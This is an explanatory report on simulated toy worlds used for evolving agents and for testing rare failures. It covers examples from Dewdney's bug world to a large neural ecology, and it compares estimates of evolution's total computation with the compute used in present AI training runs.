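# Toy universes: simulated worlds for fast evolutionary learning and for testing extreme scenarios

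## What a toy universe is and what it is used for

A toy universe is a simulated world with simplified rules, built to train, evolve or test something inside it. It can be as simple as a grid with food on some squares or as elaborate as a city full of traffic. Researchers use toy universes mainly for evolution and safety testing. In evolution, they run trial and selection over far more lives, and far faster, than nature or a laboratory allows. In safety testing, they put a system into rare or catastrophic conditions that nobody could stage physically. The two uses rely on nearly the same machinery but place different demands on it, so a world that works well for one may be useless for the other.

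### The parts

Every toy universe has a state, a complete description of the world at one moment, including where everything is, what condition it is in, and how much energy each creature has left. The simulator is the program that computes the next state from the current state and the agents' actions. An agent is anything in the world that observes and acts, from a program with a few numbers in it to a driving system or a language model. If *s*ₜ is the state at step *t* and *a*ₜ is everything the agents do at that step, the simulator draws the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ from a probability distribution T(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Because the draw is random, the same situation can turn out differently on a second run.

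Agents seldom see the whole state. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses an observation function to select the parts of the state that each agent can sense. In that paper's simulated world, an agent's observations consist of its own health and stores, the contents of its square and, in some experiments, a compass and a view of the 7 × 7 squares around it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A policy is often a neural network, and often probabilistic. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines it as a function π(*a* | *s*) that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*.

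A toy universe also needs a way to determine which policies do well. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, this is a reward function. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a number R(*s*, *a*) for taking an action in a state, and the aim is a policy with the highest expected sum of those numbers. Bejjani and colleagues use no reward and instead keep a register of which agents are alive and who their parents were. A policy succeeds in their world if there are more copies of it later.

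### A world of bugs and bacteria

A program that the columnist A. K. Dewdney described in *Scientific American* in May 1989 contains all of these parts. As Wiegand recounts in *Dewdney's BugWorld*, bugs move about a landscape scattered with motionless bacteria. They burn energy by moving and gain it by eating. The opposite edges of the landscape join, so a bug that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

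The exact numbers vary between versions. In the version Nash documents in *Simulated Evolution*, a move uses one unit of energy and eating a bacterium supplies 40. New bacteria fall in random places at a steady rate. A bug dies when it runs out of energy or gets too old. A bug that has made 800 moves and holds at least 1,000 units of energy splits in two, and each offspring gets half the energy and a slightly altered copy of the parent's genes.

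Each bug has six genes, one for each direction it can take relative to its present heading (forward, right, hard right, reverse, hard left, left). Each gene sets the probability that the bug takes that direction, and together the six make up its entire policy, which stays fixed for life. The bugs sense nothing, so they can't respond to their surroundings.

A bug that finds one bacterium every 40 moves breaks even. To breed, it has to find them more often. If it starts with 500 units, it must make 800 moves, which use 800 units, and still end with 1,000, so it needs 1,300 units from food. That is 33 bacteria, or about one every 24 moves.

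The first bugs have nearly equal genes, so they jitter on the spot, eat what is near them and mostly starve. A bug whose copying errors happen to favour going forward keeps reaching uneaten food, so it leaves more offspring, even though the program has no rule that rewards going straight. In one run that Nash logged, a distinct population of forward-movers appeared at about cycle 90 (a cycle is 800 moves, or roughly a generation).

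The result depends heavily on where the food is. If the programmer adds a rich patch in the middle, bugs that spin in circles do well because spinning keeps them inside it. A more recent version, also called *Simulated Evolution*, has eight genes, and turning uses energy, up to 8 units for a full reversal. Selection removes the reversal gene when food is distributed evenly, but the gene spreads when food appears only at 1,000 fixed pairs of neighbouring squares, because shuttling back and forth lets bugs stay at the source.

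In another experiment with that version, a circular food patch drifted across the world. This was meant to favour reversal but failed, because the creatures mostly kept up with the patch through a series of gentle turns that used little energy. The behaviour that succeeds in a toy universe can surprise the person who wrote its rules.

Two terms follow from the example. Fitness is how well a variant does by the measure that decides whether it is copied. A generation is one round of variation, life, selection and copying, though in the bug world the rounds overlap. Fitness among the bugs is implicit, since it comes down to who eats enough to split. Other worlds spell it out. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, contrasts the two approaches: Karl Sims's simulated creatures of the 1990s bred according to a score for tasks such as moving forward, whereas the programs in Thomas Ray's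 Tierra simply copied themselves until memory ran short. (Avida, a later relative of Tierra, lets programs copy faster if they solve problems that the user sets.)

Tierra also shows that a toy universe need not look like a place. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* treats processor time as Tierra's energy and computer memory as its material.

### Learning within a life, selection across lives

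Dewdney's bugs never learn, but many toy universes combine learning with selection. The inner loop is learning within one agent's life, and the outer loop is selection or tuning across many lives. *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to an organism's development. The outer loop need not involve breeding. In much AI research, it is any procedure that adjusts how an agent learns based on how well the agent did after learning.

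A recent food grid uses both loops. *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2026) puts a neural network in a 10 × 10 world with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which the network can tell apart only by colour. It sees a 7 × 7 window and can move in four directions or eat. Eating an edible item adds 1 unit of energy, and eating a poisonous one subtracts 1. Every step also uses 0.01 units multiplied by the network's size relative to the first generation. Over an episode of 100 steps, a network of the original size therefore uses the energy of one edible item, and a network twice as large uses the energy of two.

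The colours change from trial to trial, so an inborn preference for any one colour is of little use. The network has to learn during its life, by strengthening connections that were active when the reward was above its recent average. This learning is the inner loop, and its results are lost at the end of each trial. Offspring inherit the wiring, the starting weights and the settings that control learning, but not what their parents learned. Fitness is the average reward over the last 50 of 100 episodes, so early mistakes do not count against the network.

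The outer loop then selects among 150 genomes for 1,100 generations, testing each genome in ten trials. One evolutionary run therefore takes about 16.5 billion steps, which would take a single animal making one move a second more than five centuries. The team made 20 runs for each of six conditions.

They wanted to know whether birds evolve large brains because their environments change. In the simulation, populations that began in a stable world and later experienced changing seasons ended up with larger networks, in most comparisons, than populations that had lived only with change. The first group also foraged better when the changes were unpredictable.

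A rollout is one pass through a simulated world, from a starting state to an end. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses the word only for sequences that a model imagines and calls the real ones trajectories, while other authors treat the two words as synonyms. In this report, a rollout is always a run of the simulated world.

The computation those rollouts require is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second.

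### Hand-written and learned simulators

A person wrote every rule in the bug world, and the same is true of physics engines, whose rules are equations of motion. A world model is instead a simulator learned from data, usually a neural network that predicts what follows an action. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, for example, generates a world around an agent while the agent explores it. In the typical design that Oh describes, one part of the network compresses an observation into a short internal code, a second predicts the next code from the history of codes and actions, and a third can turn the code back into something like a picture.

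With a learned simulator, people don't have to write rules for how liquids pour or how pedestrians behave, which may be more than anyone knows how to do. But errors are harder to find in a learned world model than in the bug world, where a wrong rule is a line of code that someone can read. In the model, a wrong rule is spread over millions of weights, and the output may look fine.

In *The Future of Intelligence*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Demis Hassabis, the company's head, said the physics in its own models looked realistic at a casual glance but was not yet accurate enough to rely on for robotics. To measure the shortfall, the company was checking these learned simulators against conventional game engines, whose physics is hand-written, using school-laboratory experiments such as balls rolling down tracks.

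### Two uses

Evolution requires many organisms to live and die, which takes a long time in nature. Life on Earth took about four billion years to reach its present state. Even bacteria, which breed fast, evolve slowly compared with simulated organisms. Richard Lenski, a biologist who has spent years watching bacteria evolve, told Discover (2005) that an hour with the simulator Avida yielded more information than years of that work. Large animals and whole ecosystems are even harder to study because they are hard to control or measure, and Bejjani and colleagues point out that experiments on them can damage wild populations. Their simulated ecology holds more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network. On the largest map, which has about a million squares, two million steps take roughly ten hours on a single graphics processor.

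People outside biology are also interested in this use. Bejjani and colleagues want to know whether ecology could be a way to produce machine intelligence. When the podcast's host asked Hassabis about running agents through evolution inside a simulation, he answered, "I'd love to run that experiment." He liked that a researcher could run the simulation millions of times with slightly different starting conditions and compare the outcomes statistically, which is very difficult to do in the real world.

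Safety testing faces a different shortage because it needs rare events, which ordinary testing would almost never produce. If a system fails once in a million trips, a thousand test trips have about a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. More trips take money and time, and in driving or robotics, as Oh notes, real interaction can also be unsafe. There are also some conditions that nobody should stage at all. In a simulator, the tester can start from a dangerous moment, such as a child stepping out from behind a van, and run it ten thousand times with small variations.

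Both uses need rollouts that take little compute and start from states the experimenter chooses, in a world where every detail is recorded and a disaster harms nobody. Evolution produces a policy, or a finding about how policies arise, while testing produces a judgement about an existing system that may determine whether the system goes on the road.

### Fidelity depends on the question

Fidelity is how closely the simulated world matches the real one in the respects that matter for the question being studied. No simulator matches reality in everything, and adding detail takes more computation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that anyone modelling a natural system has to pick a level of detail at which to stop, one that still captures the behaviour of interest. For a living cell, he hoped that level would be proteins, so that nobody would have to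 simulate the atoms.

The bug world can be used to test whether evenly spread food that runs out locally favours creatures that travel in straight lines. It has the features this test requires: food that runs out, a penalty for moving, and inheritance with errors. Simulating the chemistry of digestion would add nothing. The layout of the food has to be accurate, though, because changing it causes spinners to evolve instead of runners. Someone who wanted to predict how a particular animal forages would have to get the layout right first, and that alone would not be enough. Heesom-Green and colleagues say that the simplicity of their own grid limits how far the results apply to biology.

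A crash rate is much harder to get from a simulator. If a driving system crashes in one out of every thousand sudden cut-ins by other cars, and almost never otherwise, its crash rate is about the frequency of cut-ins divided by a thousand. A simulator where cut-ins are half as frequent as on real roads will then give about half the true crash rate, however accurately it models tyres, brakes and rain.

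Engineers can test an evolved policy on a real machine and measure the reality gap, which is the difference between its performance in simulation and in the world. They can also study a single simulated crash and perhaps reproduce it on a test track. An estimate of how often crashes happen is harder to check, because real crashes are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency easily, which is why they needed simulation in the first place.

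## How much computation natural evolution used, and how much a simplified world could save

Evolution has produced human-level intelligence at least once, so rerunning it on a computer is one way to produce intelligence, though perhaps a very wasteful one. Whether this is feasible depends on how much computation natural evolution used and how much of that a toy universe could leave out. Two estimates put evolution's computation at roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP, assuming that brains take little computation to model. The amount a toy universe could save is far less certain. It could be 5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) or 25.

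### Counting neurons

One optimistic argument about AI is that blind evolution produced intelligence, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine a literal version of this argument, in which engineers run artificial evolution on computers, and ask how fast those computers would have to be to match the selection that happened on Earth.

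The estimate counts neurons instead of organisms because most organisms are bacteria and similar single cells, about 5 × 10³⁰ of them, which have no nervous system. Engineers can also skip much of the evolution of cells, such as the development of the molecules that supply them with energy, because computers run on electricity. Testing each variant usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain probably means letting it develop, learn and think.

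Insects dominate the neuron count. About 10¹⁹ are alive at any time, and Shulman and Bostrom assume each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, which gives 10²⁴ neurons. This is a high estimate because many small insects have only a few thousand. They multiply by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), which brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans add little to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

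The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how closely the model follows biology. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS to simulate one neuron in real time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. A model that divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than Hodgkin–Huxley. A model that treats whole groups of neurons together can take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one, or 1 to 10 FLOPS per neuron.

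Finally, they suppose that the programmers want to simulate a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, in one year. The simulation then has to run a billion times faster than life, so the speed required is 10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying that speed by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the total number of operations.

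| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS to finish in a year | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons together | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹–3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰–4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, since the same inputs give about 10³⁴. Getting 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second.

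The correction supports their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law, the long trend of cheaper computing, would not close the gap between the required speed and the 10¹⁶ FLOPS of the fastest supercomputer at the time. They assume that computing grows by an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, so a century adds 15 orders and reaches 10³¹ FLOPS, which would be just enough to meet their stated low end. With the low end corrected to 10³⁴, closing the gap would take about 120 years, and their conclusion holds.

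### Counting operations directly

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines reaches a similar figure with a shorter calculation. It estimates when anyone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The calculation multiplies the time since the first neurons evolved by the amount of computation that all nervous systems perform per second. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes it in full.

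The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the second factor, Cotra takes nematodes, a group of small worms, as the typical ancestor. There are about 10²¹ of them alive at once, and at 10,000 FLOP per second each they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Today's seven billion humans, at 10¹⁵ each, perform nearly as much. But there were far fewer people for almost all of the past, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. So the total is

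10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

In the same unit, Shulman and Bostrom's lowest estimate is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP. Its agreement with Cotra's estimate is partly luck, since one count rests on insects and the other on worms, and it holds only for the neuron model that needs the least computation. With the very simple single-neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 3,000 times Cotra's, and with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons it is about four million times Cotra's.

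Researchers have no agreed way to choose among these models, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry matters to what it computes. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, point out that published estimates for a human brain run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. Any estimate of evolution's total computation is at least that uncertain.

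Cotra calls this figure the evolution anchor and uses it as a soft upper bound. If human designs and training methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, 10⁴¹ FLOP should be enough. It is one of six anchors in Cotra's forecast, with a weight of only 10%. Sempere gives it more importance. The argument is particularly strong for people who distrust forecasts built on the details of current AI, because evolution is known to have worked.

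### A check from sunlight

Ahuja and Schmidt also try to bound evolution's computation by the energy available to life. They build on Ege Erdil's calculation, which treats the Earth as a computer that runs on sunlight. The planet takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of deep space, takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. A year of sunlight could therefore power at most about 10⁴⁷ erasures.

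Erdil then lowers the estimate for four reasons. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Physical systems fall short of Landauer's limit by four or five orders of magnitude. Most sunlight does nothing for evolution, which removes another two or three orders of magnitude, and the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two more. This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

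Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical limit with the efficiency of the human body. They divide the energy in a person's daily food by the computation the brain performs in a day, and assume that an average joule of sunlight supports no more computation than a joule of food. This yields an upper bound of about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ if they count only the energy the brain uses. Both bounds are slightly tighter than Cotra's.

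However, these bounds appear to be too low by a factor of a billion. A human body uses roughly 100 watts and, on Cotra's assumption, its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, one year of sunlight would power 4 × 10³⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess by this method is 1.8 × 10³⁷, which they present as the total for a billion years. Their maximum under Landauer's principle, 6 × 10⁴⁶, is also about the limit for one year.

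If the factor is missing, the bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ becomes 2 × 10⁴⁹. That is compatible with Cotra's estimate but too loose to improve on it. (Ahuja and Schmidt posted the work as a draft and warned that they might not have checked every fact.)

Even a correct energy bound would cover only the computation that living things performed. Ahuja and Schmidt note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so simulating evolution might take more energy than evolution got from sunlight.

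### A world for the brains to live in

Sempere objects that the neuron counts leave out the rest of the world, which a simulator also has to compute because a neuron's behaviour depends on the stimuli it receives. A computer training AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has to keep track of the board as well as run the program's neural network. To rerun evolution, a computer would also have to keep track of soil, weather, food and other animals.

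Simulating a Go board, or even a fairly rich game, takes very little computation. Sempere estimates that Minecraft, a game set in a large landscape made of blocks, runs on hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS. Running it for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible compared with 10⁴¹. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same calculation for a model of the Earth's atmosphere, using hardware capable of about 4 × 10¹³ FLOPS, and get 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Neither figure is much of a guide, because a home computer runs Minecraft for only a handful of players and an atmospheric model contains no food for organisms.

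If the brains use 10²⁵ FLOP for each simulated second, their surroundings could use another 4 × 10²⁴ without changing the total's order of magnitude. Commenters on Sempere's post spread that amount over the Earth's surface, which is about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Each 10-by-10-metre square gets nearly 10¹² FLOPS, about as much as a good graphics card provides. If the world held ten billion human-sized creatures and the simulator computed only the places where they were, each could have 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS, enough for scenery close to photographic quality.

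The same budget looks small for worms. Divided among 10²¹ nematodes, it gives each one 4,000 FLOPS. If simulating each worm's surroundings took 10¹¹ FLOPS, about what a modest graphics card provides, the environment would take 10⁴⁸ FLOP in total, ten million times as much as the brains. Perhaps worms need much less, since they sense so little of their surroundings. These estimates also exclude some overhead. Animals, air and water cross from one square to the next, so the squares can't run independently, and the simulator has to store the state of places where nothing is happening.

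Simulating evolution in molecular detail is infeasible. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose argues that selection acts on DNA, so a true upper bound has to include the molecules. In Ahuja and Schmidt's account, the calculation multiplies 10¹⁰ people by 10²⁸ atoms each, then by a million to cover other organisms and the environment. At one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is far too little, because atoms interact and the computation needed rises faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary, and they doubt that every atom in every person mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

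| World | FLOP per simulated second | FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| A graphics card for every 10-metre square of the Earth | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |
| A modest graphics card for every nematode | 10³² | 10⁴⁸ |
| Every atom, at one FLOP per second | 10⁴⁴ | 10⁶⁰ |

The spread is more than 30 orders of magnitude, so the choice of world can matter more than the neuron counts. For this reason, Sempere leaves the size of the error open and suggests looking for the least detailed world that could still produce intelligent life.

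Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation a simplified world would need, but gave up after about 15 hours. They could not determine how detailed the world must be, how large it must be (a smaller planet holds fewer organisms and so produces fewer mutations), or which parts of the past a simulation could skip. They also came to doubt that the exercise was worth doing. The evolution anchor is appealing because it is based on something that actually happened, whereas an estimate for a simplified world depends on someone's opinion about which parts of the Earth mattered.

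### What a simplified world could leave out

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the simulated world has to resemble nature. They accept that complete physical accuracy would require a hopeless amount of computation, but they think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that copies nature most closely. AI programs already develop in abstract settings such as symbolic mathematics and game tournaments. An artificial environment could select directly for abstract reasoning, whereas natural selection often favored quick instincts or good eyesight. Testing an organism's competence might also take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural life.

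They also consider robots, which would have a realistic world without anyone having to simulate it. But robots would have to live in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take them millions of years. It would also be hard to build robots that could survive and reproduce in the wild.

Natural selection itself was wasteful too, if its purpose had been to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several reasons:

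- Selection rewards intelligence only when intelligence helps an animal leave offspring. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and those costs can outweigh the benefits.
- In very dangerous environments animals die young, before the ability to learn has had time to pay off.
- Where selection for intelligence is weak, an improvement spreads slowly, and so do later improvements that depend on it.
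- Populations get stuck at designs that no small change can improve. An engineer could notice this and change how widely the search explores, or set a series of gradually harder tests.
- Much selection goes into traits that have little to do with intelligence, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

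An engineer who controls the fitness measure and the source of variation could avoid much of this. Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all anyone knows, this could reduce the computation needed by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

Starting from 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10³⁶, which is still far out of reach. A saving of 10 leaves 3 × 10³¹. A saving of 25 leaves 3 × 10¹⁶, which a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOPS would finish in half a minute. If human-level intelligence took so little computation, someone would surely have evolved it by accident. So the largest saving is believable only if the starting point is much higher, for instance because neurons need detailed models.

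None of the items on the list comes with an estimate of the computation it would save, and the savings may not multiply. Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful. For example, a programmer who removed every predator and parasite might remove much of the selection pressure for intelligence. Simulated evolution in simple worlds has so far tended to stop progressing well short of anything like animal intelligence, which suggests that a world simplified to save computation can leave out too much.

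The largest artificial ecologies are also tiny by this standard. A ten-hour run of Bejjani and colleagues' ecology would use less than 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, even if its single graphics processor performed 10¹⁵ operations per second. Cotra's estimate is about 10²¹ times as large. The failure of small experiments to produce much intelligence is therefore weak evidence about what a very large one would do.

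### Why Earth's history may understate the difficulty

All of this assumes that evolution on an Earth-like planet would usually produce intelligence if it ran again. Earth's history can't establish that directly, because of an observation selection effect. However rarely intelligence evolves, every species that can ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Observers in both would look back on an unbroken line of ancestors. In the second universe, a simulation of one planet would almost certainly fail, so the total computation needed would be that of one planet multiplied by an enormous number of attempts.

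How far this undermines the estimate depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. In the example, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more such observers if intelligence evolves easily, which outweighs almost any evidence that it evolves rarely. Shulman and Bostrom admit that many people will find this conclusion too strong to draw with almost no empirical evidence. The assumption also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided this had a nonzero prior probability.

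Under the self-sampling assumption, observers reason as if they were drawn at random from a class such as all evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that class comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so our existence doesn't favour either universe. The evidence has to come from things that observers would not automatically find.

Some evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. So once an animal has a simple nervous system, its descendants probably aren't extremely unlikely to become fairly clever. But all of these animals inherited neurons from that early ancestor, and neurons may have evolved only by luck. No other lineage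 has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by occupying the niche first.

The other source is timing. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick several locks in a row and you hear only from those who succeed. Those people will have spent about a quarter of an hour on a lock that would normally take a million years, much the same as on any other hard lock. The record of a planet where intelligence evolved therefore doesn't show how hard its hard steps were.

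The time a planet has left after its last hard step is typically about as long as the gap between two hard steps, which limits how many there were. Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. Hanson calculates that if there had been seven hard steps, only 21% of planets with intelligence would have reached it as early as Earth did. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

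Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not destroy it. Erdil has tried to quantify the effect, and Ahuja and Schmidt report the result as a correction of at most six orders of magnitude. Erdil starts from another of Hanson's models, in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10²⁰, after roughly six hard steps.

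Instead of simulating 10²⁰ planets, a programmer could simulate one planet for longer. While success is still improbable, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. With six steps, a run ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed, so a run about 2,000 times as long would replace all 10²⁰ planets. With only three hard steps, the low end of Hanson's range, it would have to be about five million times as long.

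Erdil also gives a reason not to make the correction. In Hanson's model, the hard steps are spaced about evenly, which puts the last one about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared within the past 10 million years, as Erdil argues, none of them was a hard step. With or without the correction, the anchor is between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP, not counting the computation needed to simulate a world.

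### Compared with present training runs

Current AI systems use a tiny fraction of this. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic trained most of the Claude language models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the state of the art. That limit is 15 orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10⁴¹, and it includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). The largest models may have used more, but even a hundred times more would leave a gap of 13 orders of magnitude.

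In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of the graphics processors available in 2025. The evolution anchor equals the computation in a hundred trillion such runs.

Ahuja and Schmidt had already noted that the comparison looks odd. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's estimate. In Cotra's model, the worms perform that much computation every two seconds. If FLOP directly measured progress towards intelligence, GPT-4 would have achieved about as much as two seconds of worm evolution.

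Evolution's total includes every failed lineage, while a training figure covers one successful model but not the experiments that led to it. Even if those experiments took a thousand times as much computation as the final run, which is a deliberately high guess, evolution's total would still be 12 orders of magnitude larger.

An upper bound is an amount that would be enough, so success with much less is consistent with it. The Claude models show that the bound is extremely loose for at least one way of building capable AI. Someone who expected such systems to arrive only when 10⁴¹ FLOP became affordable would have been badly wrong. The amount needed is probably still falling. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期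 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

We can learn much less from the comparison about evolving intelligence in a toy universe, because language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved and who drew on thousands of years of accumulated culture. The models get the written results without repeating the computation behind them. If about a hundred billion people have ever lived, for 30 years each on average, then at Cotra's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second their brains performed around 10³⁵ FLOP. That is a billion times the computation in one of these training runs, not counting whatever evolution used to produce the brains.

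A population that starts from random neural networks in a simulated world has no such record to learn from. It might still need far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, for the reasons Shulman and Bostrom list, but the small amount of computation used to train Claude is not evidence that it would.

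## How evolution runs in a simulated world, and what makes it fast

A simulated population can go through thousands of generations in a day, compared with about 6.6 for the bacteria in Richard Lenski's laboratory. Programmers speed up evolution by running many worlds at once, simplifying the physics, shortening lives, rewarding partial success and reducing the computation needed to test large populations. Each of these methods has a drawback. The speed matters because a single life provides very little information about which changes to make.

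### The cycle

Every run starts with an encoding, which represents an agent as data that a program can copy with errors. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of encoding for its simulated creatures, elastic threads that swim in a thick fluid. A direct encoding lists the length, angle and stiffness of every segment. An indirect encoding holds a small program or neural network that generates those numbers, so one mutation can reshape the whole body.

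If a neural network controls the agent, the simplest encoding is a list of the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The program adds a small random number to each weight, runs the altered agents in the world, copies some of them, and repeats the process with the copies. Which agents get copied can depend on an explicit score or on survival alone.

### Selection by a score

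Evolution strategies are a family of methods from the 1960s that select by score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that keeps a single set of weights, θ. In each generation, the program makes *n* copies of θ and adds a different set of random numbers, σε, to each. The size of the mutations is σ. Each copy lives through one episode and gets a score *F*. The program then updates the weights:

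θ(new) = θ + α × (1/*n*σ) × (*F*₁ε₁ + *F*₂ε₂ + … + *Fₙ*εₙ)

Each term in the sum is a mutation multiplied by its score, so higher-scoring mutations count for more. The learning rate α sets how far the weights move.

If a network has one weight, equal to 2.0, and σ is 0.1, two copies with ε = +1 and ε = −1 have weights of 2.1 and 1.9. If they score 12 and 10, the sum is 12 − 10 = 2. Dividing it by *n*σ = 0.2 gives 10, the slope of the score with respect to the weight. If α is 0.01, the new weight is 2.0 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.1. In a real network each copy changes thousands of weights at once, so the program has to average over many copies to identify which changes mattered.

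This scheme uses the scores of the whole generation to make one update, and no individual carries over to the next generation. Every copy in the next generation starts from the same parent.

Salimans and colleagues refined the method by testing mutations in mirrored pairs, as in the example, and by replacing raw scores with ranks so that one freak result could not dominate the update. The method also suits large clusters of computers, because each processor only has to send out its score. The others already have its random seed and can regenerate its mutations. With 1,440 processors, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes.

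### Selection by survival

The ecology that Bejjani and colleagues built at Harvard has no score. Its agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses a little water and energy. The water returns to the landscape and flows downhill. The energy is lost, but more grows slowly on biomass that no agent is carrying. The total biomass never changes. An agent needs a fixed amount for its own body, and it can reproduce only after gathering enough extra biomass to make another body.

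At each step an agent can rest, turn left or right, move forward, eat one of the three resources, reproduce or, in some experiments, attack. An attack kills everything in the 3 × 3 block of squares ahead. An agent that runs short of a resource loses health quickly, and ageing does a little more damage at every step, so even a well-fed agent eventually dies. When an agent dies, whatever it was carrying falls on its square.

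The policy is a network with no memory and roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. A child gets its parent's weights, with random noise (standard deviation 0.03) added to each. Aaron Walsman, the project's leader, told John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, that mutation is the only way an agent changes. The amount of noise doesn't need to be tuned precisely. In tests on a medium-sized map, noise between 0.006 and about 0.08 usually produced the behaviour the team was looking for. Populations tended to die out with noise of 0.003, and always did with 0.3.

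That behaviour was long-distance foraging on a map called Beach, where dry land borders the sea. In a typical run without a compass, the agents on land soon died of thirst while those in the water multiplied. Some swimmers then wandered ashore and could not find their way back. Each death there moved biomass from the sea to the land, until too little remained in the water to support a population. The last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

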